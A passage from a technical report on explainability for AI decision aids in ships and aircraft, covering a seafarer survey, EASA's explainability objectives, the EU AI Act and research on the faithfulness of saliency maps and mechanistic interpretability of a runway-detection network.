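*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of how seafarers react to importance scores. The survey ran from December 2025 to mid-April 2026 and recruited professionals and nautical students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch.

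Each respondent played the master of a ship whose officer had called for help too late. They looked at images from an electronic chart and from AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their identity and position, and wrote down what they noticed and what they would do. Then they saw the same situation with the output of a "maritime assistant", which gave a decision and importance scores for speed and rudder. Jirak, Maes and colleagues (2025) chose this order in *From Sea to System* so that the first answer could serve as a baseline. The first scenario was a clear encounter, and the second was ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

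The assistant did not exist. The researchers had prepared its output themselves, and its advice was always correct.

Respondents found the output easy to understand. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 1.7 to the statement that they had difficulty understanding it. They seldom changed their minds, and the median response to "After seeing the assistant, I changed what I intended to do" was 2. Most respondents had already read the situations as the researchers expected, so correct advice gave them nothing to change, and the low score does not mean that the explanations failed.

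Trust was almost the same in both scenarios. Jirak and colleagues measured it with 11 statements from an established questionnaire and found no significant difference (p = 0.936). Respondents tended to disagree with statements that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements. The scores might well have changed if the assistant had made a mistake in one of the scenarios.

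The explanation ratings are harder to interpret. On explanation-satisfaction scales, people rate how much they agree with statements about an explanation, and researchers usually combine the answers into one score. That makes sense only if the statements measure the same thing. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the answers rise and fall together, was above 0.9 for the trust questionnaire in both scenarios, but 0.633 and 0.609 for the eight statements about the explanations, which the team had adapted from an existing scale. Further analysis found three separate factors behind the answers to those eight statements.

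The statements measure different things: whether the output was clear, whether it was distracting, whether the decision was useful, and whether the respondent would follow the assistant. A combined score would rate an officer who finds an explanation clear but refuses to follow it the same as one who is confused but obedient. Willingness to override the assistant also lowered the score. Operators should override an assistant that is wrong, so a higher score may reflect worse reliance.

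The survey could not test whether the importance scores were faithful to a model's computation, because the assistant had no model behind it. It also could not separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the advice, since nobody saw the advice alone. Respondents rated their own understanding and did not have to predict what the assistant would do next. They worked from still images, which Jirak and colleagues consider a possible reason why so many people dropped out. Those who stayed may have been more favourable to the idea than those who left.

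Most importantly, testing people with correct advice can't establish whether an explanation helps them catch bad advice. Several respondents raised this problem in written comments, where they worried about faulty sensors, jammed or falsified GPS signals, and traffic that develops over several encounters. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and others feared that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic without the assistant.

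## The European aviation regulator's explainability objectives

The Antwerp researchers could make up their assistant's reasons, but a manufacturer would have to convince the European regulator that any reasons it showed pilots were valid. The regulator's 2024 guidance gives no method for doing so.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts aviation rules for the European Union. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which sets 19 numbered explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19. A company seeking approval, called the applicant, has to satisfy the objectives that apply to its system. For many of them, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of satisfying the objective that it expects to accept.

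The paper is guidance, not law, but companies cannot safely ignore it. EASA said in its May 2023 AI Roadmap 2.0 that it was already applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects. It did so through special conditions, which are requirements written for a product that the existing rules do not fit.

### Explainability for engineers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It divides explainability by audience. Development and post-operational explainability (EXP-01 to EXP-09) serves engineers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who want to know how the model works internally. Operational explainability (EXP-10 to EXP-19) serves end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who want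 reasons relevant to their current task.

EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition for both kinds of explainability, since explaining a model is of little use until its performance has been established. The applicant must state how much the model's performance could drop on unseen data, show that the model stays stable across its whole operational design domain, and confirm that this verification is complete. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a 2026 paper on certifying neural networks, points out that statistical testing alone can't satisfy such objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input.

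One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into small boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls providing evidence of completeness a significant engineering hurdle when a domain has many dimensions. Ten conditions, each split into ten bands, make ten billion boxes, so a million test cases would leave at least 99.99% of them empty.

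EASA acknowledges that a complex network may remain opaque even after learning assurance, and it wants explanations to reduce that opacity. If the explanations are also insufficient, the applicant can add what EASA calls safety risk mitigation, for example a monitor that checks the network's output and can switch to a conventional backup, or a way for the pilot to turn the function off. An applicant can therefore get approval without fully explaining its network, provided that it contains the remaining risk.

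### What the company owes engineers, certifiers and investigators

One of EASA's examples of a system that needs explaining to its user is an assistant that recommends where to divert a flight. Suppose a company has built such an assistant using a neural network trained on past and simulated diversions. Fog has closed an airliner's destination airport. The aircraft has 3,600 kg of fuel, burns 40 kg a minute and must land with at least 1,200 kg (all figures are invented).

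| Airport | Flying time | Fuel left on landing | Crosswind |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 minutes | 2,600 kg | 33 knots (the aircraft's limit is 30) |
| Y | 40 minutes | 2,000 kg | 12 knots |
| Z | 55 minutes | 1,400 kg | 8 knots |

The assistant recommends Y.

Under EXP-01, the company lists everyone, other than end users, who needs explanations, along with their roles and expertise. Under EXP-02, it works out what explanations each of them needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that the model does nothing unintended. Bias could arise, for example, if crews in the training data often chose airports where their airline had ground staff. The network may then have learned to favour those airports even when another is safer.

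EXP-03 requires the company to identify and document explanation methods that meet these needs. For a whole model, EASA's examples include generating the inputs that most excite a part of the network. For a single output, they include saliency maps (heat maps of the pixels that influenced the result) and local approximation, in which a simple model approximates the network around one case. EASA calls the list illustrative, and it mainly suits networks that process images. For the diversion assistant, the company might choose SHAP. But Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that SHAP's shares could be no better than a guess at whether the network favours airports with ground staff. An engineer could learn more by changing which airports have ground staff in the input and running the assistant again. EASA sets no test of whether a documented method can provide the information the company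 chose it for.

EXP-04 to EXP-08 deal with the system's limits while it runs. The assistant must indicate the confidence level of its recommendation (EXP-04). It must also monitor whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain (EXP-05), whether its outputs stay within specified performance limits (EXP-06) and whether its confidence level stays within specified limits (EXP-07). The company must ensure that the monitoring results are recorded (EXP-08).

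EXP-05 covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range, which makes it more demanding than it looks. Heavy rain, a short runway and a full load may each be ordinary, but the network's training data may never have included all three together, and a check on ranges alone would miss this.

A confidence figure is a weaker safeguard. EASA wants it to be based on measurements or on a quantified uncertainty, which rules out an arbitrary number, but a network can still assign high confidence to a wrong output. A confidence figure also did not help the students in a study by Pharmer and colleagues.

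EXP-09 requires recording enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. Recording must start automatically, no later than the system starts, and continue while the system operates. EASA intends the data for the airline's own safety monitoring, the manufacturer's continuing checks on its product, and official accident investigations. Airlines and manufacturers need enough data to detect a departure from expected behaviour and determine when it happened and how severe it was. Investigators also need to see when communication between the pilot and the system broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the pilot's workstation. On an aircraft, the data must be stored in crashworthy memory that retains it for long periods without power. The MASS Code, which calls for a "complete record" of a ship's operations, is vaguer.

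The means of compliance for EXP-09 call for recording inputs and outputs, but not the system's reasons. This is probably wise, since a recorded reason may be wrong, as the IEEE standard's drafters recognised. EASA's separate configuration management objective requires the company to track and archive versions. If the model does not keep learning in service, an investigator with the inputs and the right version can rerun the decision and change one input at a time.

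### What the pilot should receive

For each output that matters to the pilot's task, the company must characterise the need for an explanation (EXP-10). The explanation must be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11). It must also be relevant, which EASA defines as allowing the pilot to judge whether the recommendation is appropriate (EXP-12). EASA suggests six kinds of content that could make an explanation relevant.

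| Suggested content | In the diversion assistant |
|---|---|
| The goal | Land safely with reserve fuel, then limit the delay |
| The assumptions and context of the training | Twin-engine jets over Europe, with no cases of volcanic ash |
| The usual way of reasoning | Rule out airports beyond a limit, then rank the rest |
| The contextual elements it considered | Fuel, wind, runway length, visibility |
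| The trade-off | Y costs 600 kg more fuel than X but has 21 knots less crosswind |
| The sources | The wind at X comes from a report 50 minutes old |

The last line may be the most useful to the pilot. She can radio the tower at X and learn that the crosswind has dropped to 22 knots, which makes X the better choice. She learns almost nothing from the goal, since she has the same one. EASA doesn't require all six, and a screen showing them all would be hard to read in a busy cockpit.

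EXP-11, EXP-12 and EXP-17 (on validity) cover comprehension, better decisions and faithfulness. The MASS Code has nothing as complete. But EASA sets no pass mark for any of the three, and its means of compliance for EXP-12 largely repeats the objective before listing what an explanation might contain. A company could therefore just ask a few pilots whether the screen seems helpful, although a more careful one would test pilots in a simulator with and without the explanation, and include some wrong recommendations.

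EXP-13 concerns the level of detail in explanations. EASA acknowledges that a long explanation takes mental effort to follow and may be useless in an emergency, while a terse one may leave the user without an understanding of the recommendation. In the study by van de Merwe and colleagues, navigators took longer when they could see the system's reasoning. EXP-14 covers how users can customise the level of detail when the system allows it.

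A user's trust in the system, one of the factors EASA lists under EXP-13, is a poor basis for deciding how much detail to show. EASA suggests that a user who trusts the system might accept less detail, while a user with low trust might request more. People do behave this way, but the pilot who trusts the assistant too much is the one most likely to accept Y without calling the tower, and under this approach she would see the least about the age of the wind report. A separate ethics objective, ET-02, requires that the system bear "no risk of creating over-reliance", which no system that is usually right could strictly satisfy.

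EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover the timing of explanations. The company must decide when explanations appear, and the pilot must be able to ask for one, or for more detail. If an action would affect the flight, EASA wants the pilot to get the information before the system acts. Its example is a system that lowers the undercarriage, which changes how the aircraft performs. In time-critical situations, EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations.

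EASA also counts training as a form of explanation and calls it "latent explainability". A pilot who learned in training that the assistant rules out airports by crosswind before it compares fuel can work out why it didn't choose a particular airport. But she can't know from training that today's wind report is old.

The last two objectives concern the system's limits. Pilots' training and instructions must include procedures for handling the monitoring results (EXP-18), and pilots must learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19). The officers of the Royal Majesty lacked the kind of warning that EXP-19 requires. Including these two, eight of the 19 explainability objectives concern confidence, limits or records, which are matters of transparency and don't involve reasons.

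### EXP-17 and the missing method

EXP-17 consists of one sentence: for each output relevant to the task, the applicant "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA does not define validity or give a means of compliance. Several other objectives also lack a means of compliance, but most are easy to check. For example, an inspector can check whether a training manual has a procedure for a low-confidence warning. The validity of an explanation is harder to check, because nobody can tell from a screen whether "Y, because the crosswind at X is above the limit" is the actual reason the network chose Y.

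The natural reading of EXP-17 is that a valid explanation is true of the system, which makes the objective a requirement of faithfulness, but some applicants may read it differently. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), written for AI agents that control simulated air traffic over the United Kingdom, applies several of EASA's objectives. It concludes that evidence of validity "naturally comes from" assessments in which people judge how well the agents plan. An experienced controller can tell whether a stated reason would justify a plan, but not whether the agent used that reason, so a program that wrote plausible reasons after making its plans could do very well in these assessments.

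For the diversion assistant, the company could test validity by rerunning the case with a crosswind of 20 knots at X instead of 33. If the assistant now recommends X, the stated reason passes the test. If it still recommends Y, the crosswind may have had nothing to do with the choice, perhaps because the network favours airports with ground staff. Alternatively, X may have a further disadvantage, such as a closed taxiway, that was enough to rule it out even in calm air. In that case the explanation was true but incomplete, and the company could find the missing reason by also reopening the taxiway in the simulation.

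An applicant could run this test on thousands of cases drawn from the whole operational design domain and report how often the stated reason fails. As with ship A's detector, showing that the failure rate meets a limit of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. EASA and the applicant would have to agree on the limit and on how far to change an input before expecting a different answer.

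The company could also avoid the problem by having the network predict only the wind on arrival and the fuel burn, and having conventional code apply the limits and rank the airports. The assistant could then take its reasons from that code, much as Jose and colleagues' ship planner does. The predictions would remain unexplained, but the company could check them against the actual wind and fuel burn. It would lose any skill in weighing airports that the network might have learned but the programmers could not write down.

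EASA has fair reasons for its silence. It describes explainability as a key area of current research and expects to add means of compliance as better techniques emerge. Endorsing one technique too early could also tie companies to it. But EASA could require a test of validity without endorsing any way of producing explanations. For example, a test could change the input that an explanation gives as the reason and check whether the output changes. This works whether the explanation is a heat map, a sentence or a list of weights.

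### More authority, different explanations

How much the pilot needs to know depends on what the system is allowed to do without her. EASA sorts systems into AI levels by how they divide authority between person and machine, and Issue 02 lists the anticipated need for operational explanations at each level. The diversion assistant could be designed for any of these levels.

| AI level | What the assistant does | What EASA expects by way of explanation |
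|---|---|---|
| 1A | Marks the airports within range on a map | Nothing beyond existing rules for cockpit displays |
| 1B | Recommends Y and leaves the decision and the flying to the pilot | Enough to support the pilot's decision |
| 2A | Sets up the route to Y under an agreed division of tasks, while the pilot can override it | Feedback on what it has decided and done, balanced against the effort of reading it |
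| 2B | Discusses the options with the pilot and revises the plan | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a shared goal |
| 3A | Diverts the aircraft itself, while someone on the ground can override it | Enough for that person to know when to override |
| 3B | Diverts the aircraft with nobody supervising | None, because there is no end user |

EASA's expectations for operational explanations rise steadily up to Level 3A and then disappear. This follows from EASA's definitions, since operational explanations are for end users and a Level 3B system has no end users. Certifiers and investigators still need explanations, and EASA expects the development objectives to matter at every level. These objectives matter more once the pilot is removed, because nobody is left on board to notice a mistake.

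However, EASA's definition of an end user excludes some of the people a system affects. One of its examples for Level 3B is fully autonomous control of a sector of airspace. Pilots flying through that sector would receive instructions from the system, and a pilot told to descend towards a storm would want to know why. A ship with no operator raises a similar problem because the crews of other vessels have to work out what it will do.

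Level 2B carries a different risk, because EASA wants such a system to be able to propose alternatives and support its positions. If the pilot says the wind at X has dropped, a system that argues well might talk her out of a correct decision.

The AI level is separate from criticality, which is the harm a failure could do. Even a Level 1A display can be safety-critical if the crew depends on it. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that it would at first accept airborne systems using supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only if the parts containing the model were below levels A and B, the two most critical. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it would accept only level D. The diversion assistant's developer would therefore first have to show that bad advice could not cause the most serious failures, for example because the pilot always checks the fuel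 independently.

### From a concept paper towards rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal prepares for AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. Its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. In EASA's system, an acceptable means of compliance is a standard way to meet a rule, and a company may propose an alternative if it can show that it works as well. A missing method is therefore a bigger problem here than in a concept paper, because each applicant would have to negotiate one.

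The proposal does not yet connect to the rules that a pilot or manufacturer follows today. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as planning a second NPA to link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA's description of the rulemaking task says these include the regulations on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic management, drone airspace and aerodromes. In *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, Halldale expected the second NPA in 2026, but EASA did not include it when listing its recent work that September. The same month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

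The other step was Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the final concept paper planned under the current roadmap. It adds Level 3 systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 had postponed. Issue 02 would therefore not have covered a model like the one from Osaka.

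The division between operational and development explainability survives in Issue 03, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a June 2026 blog post about the proposal's opening chapters. The post also describes three additions:

- A new Level 0 covers systems that analyse information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- Level 3 systems can have remote oversight, in which a person steps in when the system raises an alert, or delegated oversight, in which a separate system takes the place of the watchful human.
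- A system that makes flying safer overall may qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its criticality would otherwise demand, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. Issue 02 ruled out any reduction for the parts that contain the model.

Remote oversight makes EXP-05 and EXP-07 far more important than they are in a crewed cockpit. A person who looks only when an alert sounds will not see a mistake that the monitoring misses. Delegated oversight may leave nobody to read an explanation during the flight.

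Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also show EASA redistributing the ethics objectives of Issue 02. The duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI moves to explainability, and over-reliance moves to human factors. Moving over-reliance is sensible because human-factors specialists can measure it in a simulator, whereas an ethics assessment would probably have covered it with a question on a form.

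EASA's public summaries of the two proposals describe their scope and structure. They do not mention dropping any of the 19 explainability objectives or providing a method for EXP-17. Issue 03 was still a proposal in September 2026, so Issue 02 was the latest final version.

That month, EASA (2026) told aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific that explainability means the information people need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". The 2024 definition was about how a system produces its results. The newer wording puts more weight on what the system is for and where it stops working, although it comes from a summary for foreign regulators and changes no requirement. EASA also warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

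### How the AI Act reaches a cockpit or a ship's bridge

EASA's proposals are partly a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that state their capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the systems effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to override or stop them.

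The Act leaves aviation products largely to aviation law, so these articles do not bind an aircraft manufacturer directly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. When the European Commission adopts aviation rules about AI used as a safety component, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. EASA drafts the technical content and, on its page for NPA 2025-07, presents the proposal as a response to those requirements.

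"Take into account" leaves room for judgement. The diversion assistant's maker would have to meet the requirements that EASA and the Commission based on Article 13, rather than prove compliance with Article 13 itself, and those requirements could be stricter or looser than the original. EXP-12 is arguably stricter already, since it ties the explanation to a pilot's ability to judge one particular decision.

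Article 105 of the Act also amends the Marine Equipment Directive, so the Commission must take the same requirements into account when it sets technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. The directive covers equipment that international conventions require a flag state to approve, and it takes most of its standards from those conventions. IMO has produced no counterpart to the 19 objectives, so the Commission has much less to build on than EASA does.

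The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its general date of application was 2 August 2026. It originally set 2 August 2027 for high-risk systems in regulated products, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. Pilots and navigators do not gain a right to an explanation on any of these dates. In aviation, such a right depends on when the EU adopts the specifications and links them to its existing rules.

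### The American approach

The FAA has also issued initial guidance on AI, but its best-documented approval work has been done project by project. The evidence listed for one such project, Collins's cruising-level network, did not include reasons for individual recommendations.

In Europe, the same network would probably count as Level 1B, because it recommends an action and leaves the pilot to take it. Collins would then have had to consider what a pilot needs to know about each recommendation and how to show that the answer was valid. That extra work might add little safety when a pilot can ignore the advice without danger, but it could add a good deal when the advice concerns a diversion with limited fuel, since the pilot may have only one chance to reject bad advice.

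In the United States, *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the human side of using AI in the FAA's own systems. The FAA was also in the group that helped EASA develop NPA 2025-07, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon. Manufacturers that sell the same aircraft in Europe and the United States have an interest in a single definition of a valid explanation.

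## Looking inside vision networks: heat maps and a runway-landing system

An engineer can test whether the diversion assistant's stated reason is the real one by changing the crosswind and running the assistant again. This is harder with a network that reads camera images. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a pilot would not recognise any single one as a reason. Developers often explain such networks with saliency maps, the heat maps that EASA lists as an example of an explanation method.

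### How software draws a heat map

One way to make a heat map is to cover parts of the image. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, show this with a photograph of a helicopter. The software moves a plain rectangle across the picture and records how far the network's probability for "helicopter" falls at each position. The map is brightest where covering the picture lowers the probability most.

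Gradient maps are quicker to compute. If S(x) is the network's score for "ship" on image x, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

For each pixel, this derivative is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The software computes all 150,528 derivatives in one backward pass through the network and usually displays their sizes as brightness. They only describe the effect of small changes. If the network's score for "ship" is already near its maximum, brightening one pixel of the hull may barely change it. The hull then looks dark on the map, even though covering it would remove the detection.

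Several popular methods modify the gradient. Integrated Gradients averages it over images that range from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the pixel values. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient is passed back through the network, which gives crisp outlines.

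A toy network with two pixels shows what can go wrong with guided backpropagation. Pixel a has the value 2 and pixel b the value 1. One internal unit computes a + b and another computes a − b, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The last layer adds 3 times the first unit's output to −2 times the second's, so the score is 3 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 7.

| Weights in the last layer | Score | Gradient for a and b | Guided backpropagation for a and b |
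|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 7 | 1 and 5 | 3 and 3 |
| 1 and −4 | −1 | −3 and 5 | 1 and 1 |

In the first network, the gradient correctly shows that pixel b matters five times as much as pixel a. Guided backpropagation drops the second unit because its weight is negative, so it rates the pixels equally. In the second network, brightening pixel a lowers the score instead of raising it. The guided map still shows two equally bright pixels, so a viewer could not tell that the network had changed.

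### Random weights and shuffled labels

Full-sized networks have the same problem. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a map can explain a network only if it changes when the network does. Their two tests became the standard first check on heat maps.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from output to input. At every stage they drew new maps and measured how much these resembled the originals. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should look very different from those of one trained on the correct labels.

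| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated Gradients | The object's outline stays visible, but positive and negative values are scrambled | Similar |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still highlights plausible parts of the object |

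The outline remains visible in Integrated Gradients partly because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. Black background pixels have a value of zero, so the product there is zero and the object stands out even if the gradients are random.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. So if a developer shows a certifier a heat map with a neatly outlined hull, the outline may come from the photograph alone.

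Cima and colleagues cite this result as a warning that explanation methods can create false confidence. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, calls for developers to document a test of this kind, such as retraining on random labels. Ships and aircraft mostly need detectors, which both name and locate objects in an image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests from classifiers, which only name what is in an image, to detectors.

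### What a pass or a failure is worth

Later researchers accepted the principle but found faults in the tests. Yona and Greenfeld's *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the task. They built images containing two objects and trained separate networks to name one or the other. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues' *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes earlier work finding that Integrated Gradients also passes the weight test if the comparison keeps the plus and minus signs.

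Binder and colleagues raise more serious objections of their own. The 2018 tests reward maps that change a lot. A method that produced pure random noise would get a nearly perfect score, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they did well on the tests.

The second objection is that randomizing the weights near the output leaves the earlier layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to an empty stretch of water, the water stays irrelevant whatever the later layers do, and an accurate map should still show it as dark. Some networks also have shortcuts that carry signals past a layer, so replacing that layer's weights barely changes the output.

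Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with a direct one, in which they blurred the patches that each map rated highest and measured how far the network's score fell. In the blurring test, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. They conclude that the weight test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

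Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, repaired the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The other avoids comparing maps altogether. It measures the entropy H of each map, roughly how disordered its values are, before and after randomising the entire network:

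score = (H after − H before) / H before.

A faithful map should become more disordered when the network does, so its score should be positive. None of the ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and data, and Hedström and colleagues judge that all ten performed poorly in absolute terms.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) therefore describes passing such a test as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A pass shows a certifier only that the heat map depends on the network in some way. A failure is a good reason to ask questions, though the task or the network's design may have caused it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a more recent review, still lists the weight test among its measures of faithfulness.

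### A false cue that nobody suspects

Suppose most of a detector's training images of fishing boats came from one harbour camera that prints its name in the corner. The network might learn to recognise the printed name instead of the boats. It would do well on test images from the same camera but fail at sea. Developers often recommend heat maps for catching this sort of mistake.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that by planting false cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue to an unrelated image made it choose the linked category more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained sound networks, which chose that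 category less than 10% of the time in the same test.

Since they knew the defective network relied on the tag, they also knew that a correct heat map should highlight only the tag. The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays. The figures measure how similar two maps look, where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
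|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network on a tagged image, against the correct map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on a tagged image, against the same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Defective against sound network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when it is in the picture (first row), but they highlight it only somewhat less when the network does not use it (second row). An engineer who saw a bright tag therefore could not be sure that anything was wrong.

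In the third row, the engineer doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without one. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same maps for the two networks. The other methods give maps that differ more, but the engineer has only one network and so can't make that comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when it was present.

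Adebayo and colleagues examined two other kinds of explanation. One, called TCAV, measures how strongly an output depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the engineer defines with examples. The other ranks training images by their influence on an output. Both could reveal the tag, but only to someone who already thought to look for it.

In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible false cues. The table shows the median ratings.

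| Explanation shown | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious about the defective network, even without a warning, but a median response of 3 means they were undecided. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV tended to reject the network.

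*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, proposing a different measure by which some explanations may reveal unknown false cues. The disagreement is about how much information the explanations contain, and it does not affect the findings on how the 200 people used them.

Heat maps can still help developers find faults. Cima and colleagues show an aircraft detector that labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a triangular, cone-like part. A developer who finds such an error knows the detector has a fault, but even many sensible-looking maps are weak evidence that no such error exists.

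### A network that finds the corners of a runway

A heat map shows where in an image the network responds, but not what it computes there. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026), Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford University apply this approach to an aircraft landing system, with certification in mind. They accept that nobody can yet explain a deep network completely, and look for conditions that any trustworthy landing network would have to meet.

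The network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image. Another program then uses their positions and the runway's known dimensions to work out where the aircraft is. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, so an error of more than two pixels can make the calculated position wrong by hundreds of metres.

The network divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide. A vision transformer (a type of network that lets patches exchange information) turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers called an embedding. For each corner, a small final layer scores all the patches and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The predicted corner is the weighted average of the patch centres. For example, if a patch centred 105 pixels from the left edge has a weight of 0.75 and its neighbour at 119 pixels has a weight of 0.25,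 the predicted corner is 108.5 pixels from the left edge.

The final layer has only about 1,500 weights, too few for much computation, so whatever the network has learned about runways must be in the embeddings. Valentin and colleagues therefore concentrated on those.

They trained it on LARDv2, a collection of approach images from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. On new images, the median error was 1.9 pixels. The mean was higher, at 4.4 pixels, because the network did badly when something hid the runway or part of it was out of frame. They consider the median error typically acceptable for the next step, although half the errors were larger.

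The team made two simplifications that matter for safety. They cropped every image so that the runway was in view, assuming that some other system would find it first. Because many airports have parallel runways, they also painted a small coloured square in the corner of the image to show which one to use: red for left, blue for right and green for centre.

### Taking the embeddings apart

The 384 numbers in an embedding do not each stand for something recognisable. Valentin and colleagues assume that the network represents a feature, such as a painted marking, as a direction, meaning a particular combination of all 384. They call these directions atoms. An embedding z is then approximately a sum of a few atoms d, each multiplied by a strength x:

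z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most eight strengths different from zero.

The K-SVD algorithm finds the atoms. It starts with 512 of them, then repeatedly chooses up to eight that best reproduce each embedding and adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error. The finished set reproduced more than 90% of the variation in a batch of embeddings not used in the fitting.

The next step was to separate atoms that respond to the runway, called contentful, from those that respond to the look of the image, called stylistic. All four image sources show runways, but each has its own colours and textures. An atom for runway markings should therefore be active about equally often in all four, while an atom for one simulator's grass should not. The measure is the standard deviation of the four rates divided by their mean. With invented rates for two atoms, it works like this:

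| | Simulator | Google Earth | Satellite map 1 | Satellite map 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom P | 10% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Atom Q | 0% | 1% | 2% | 17% | 5% | 7.0% | 1.4 |

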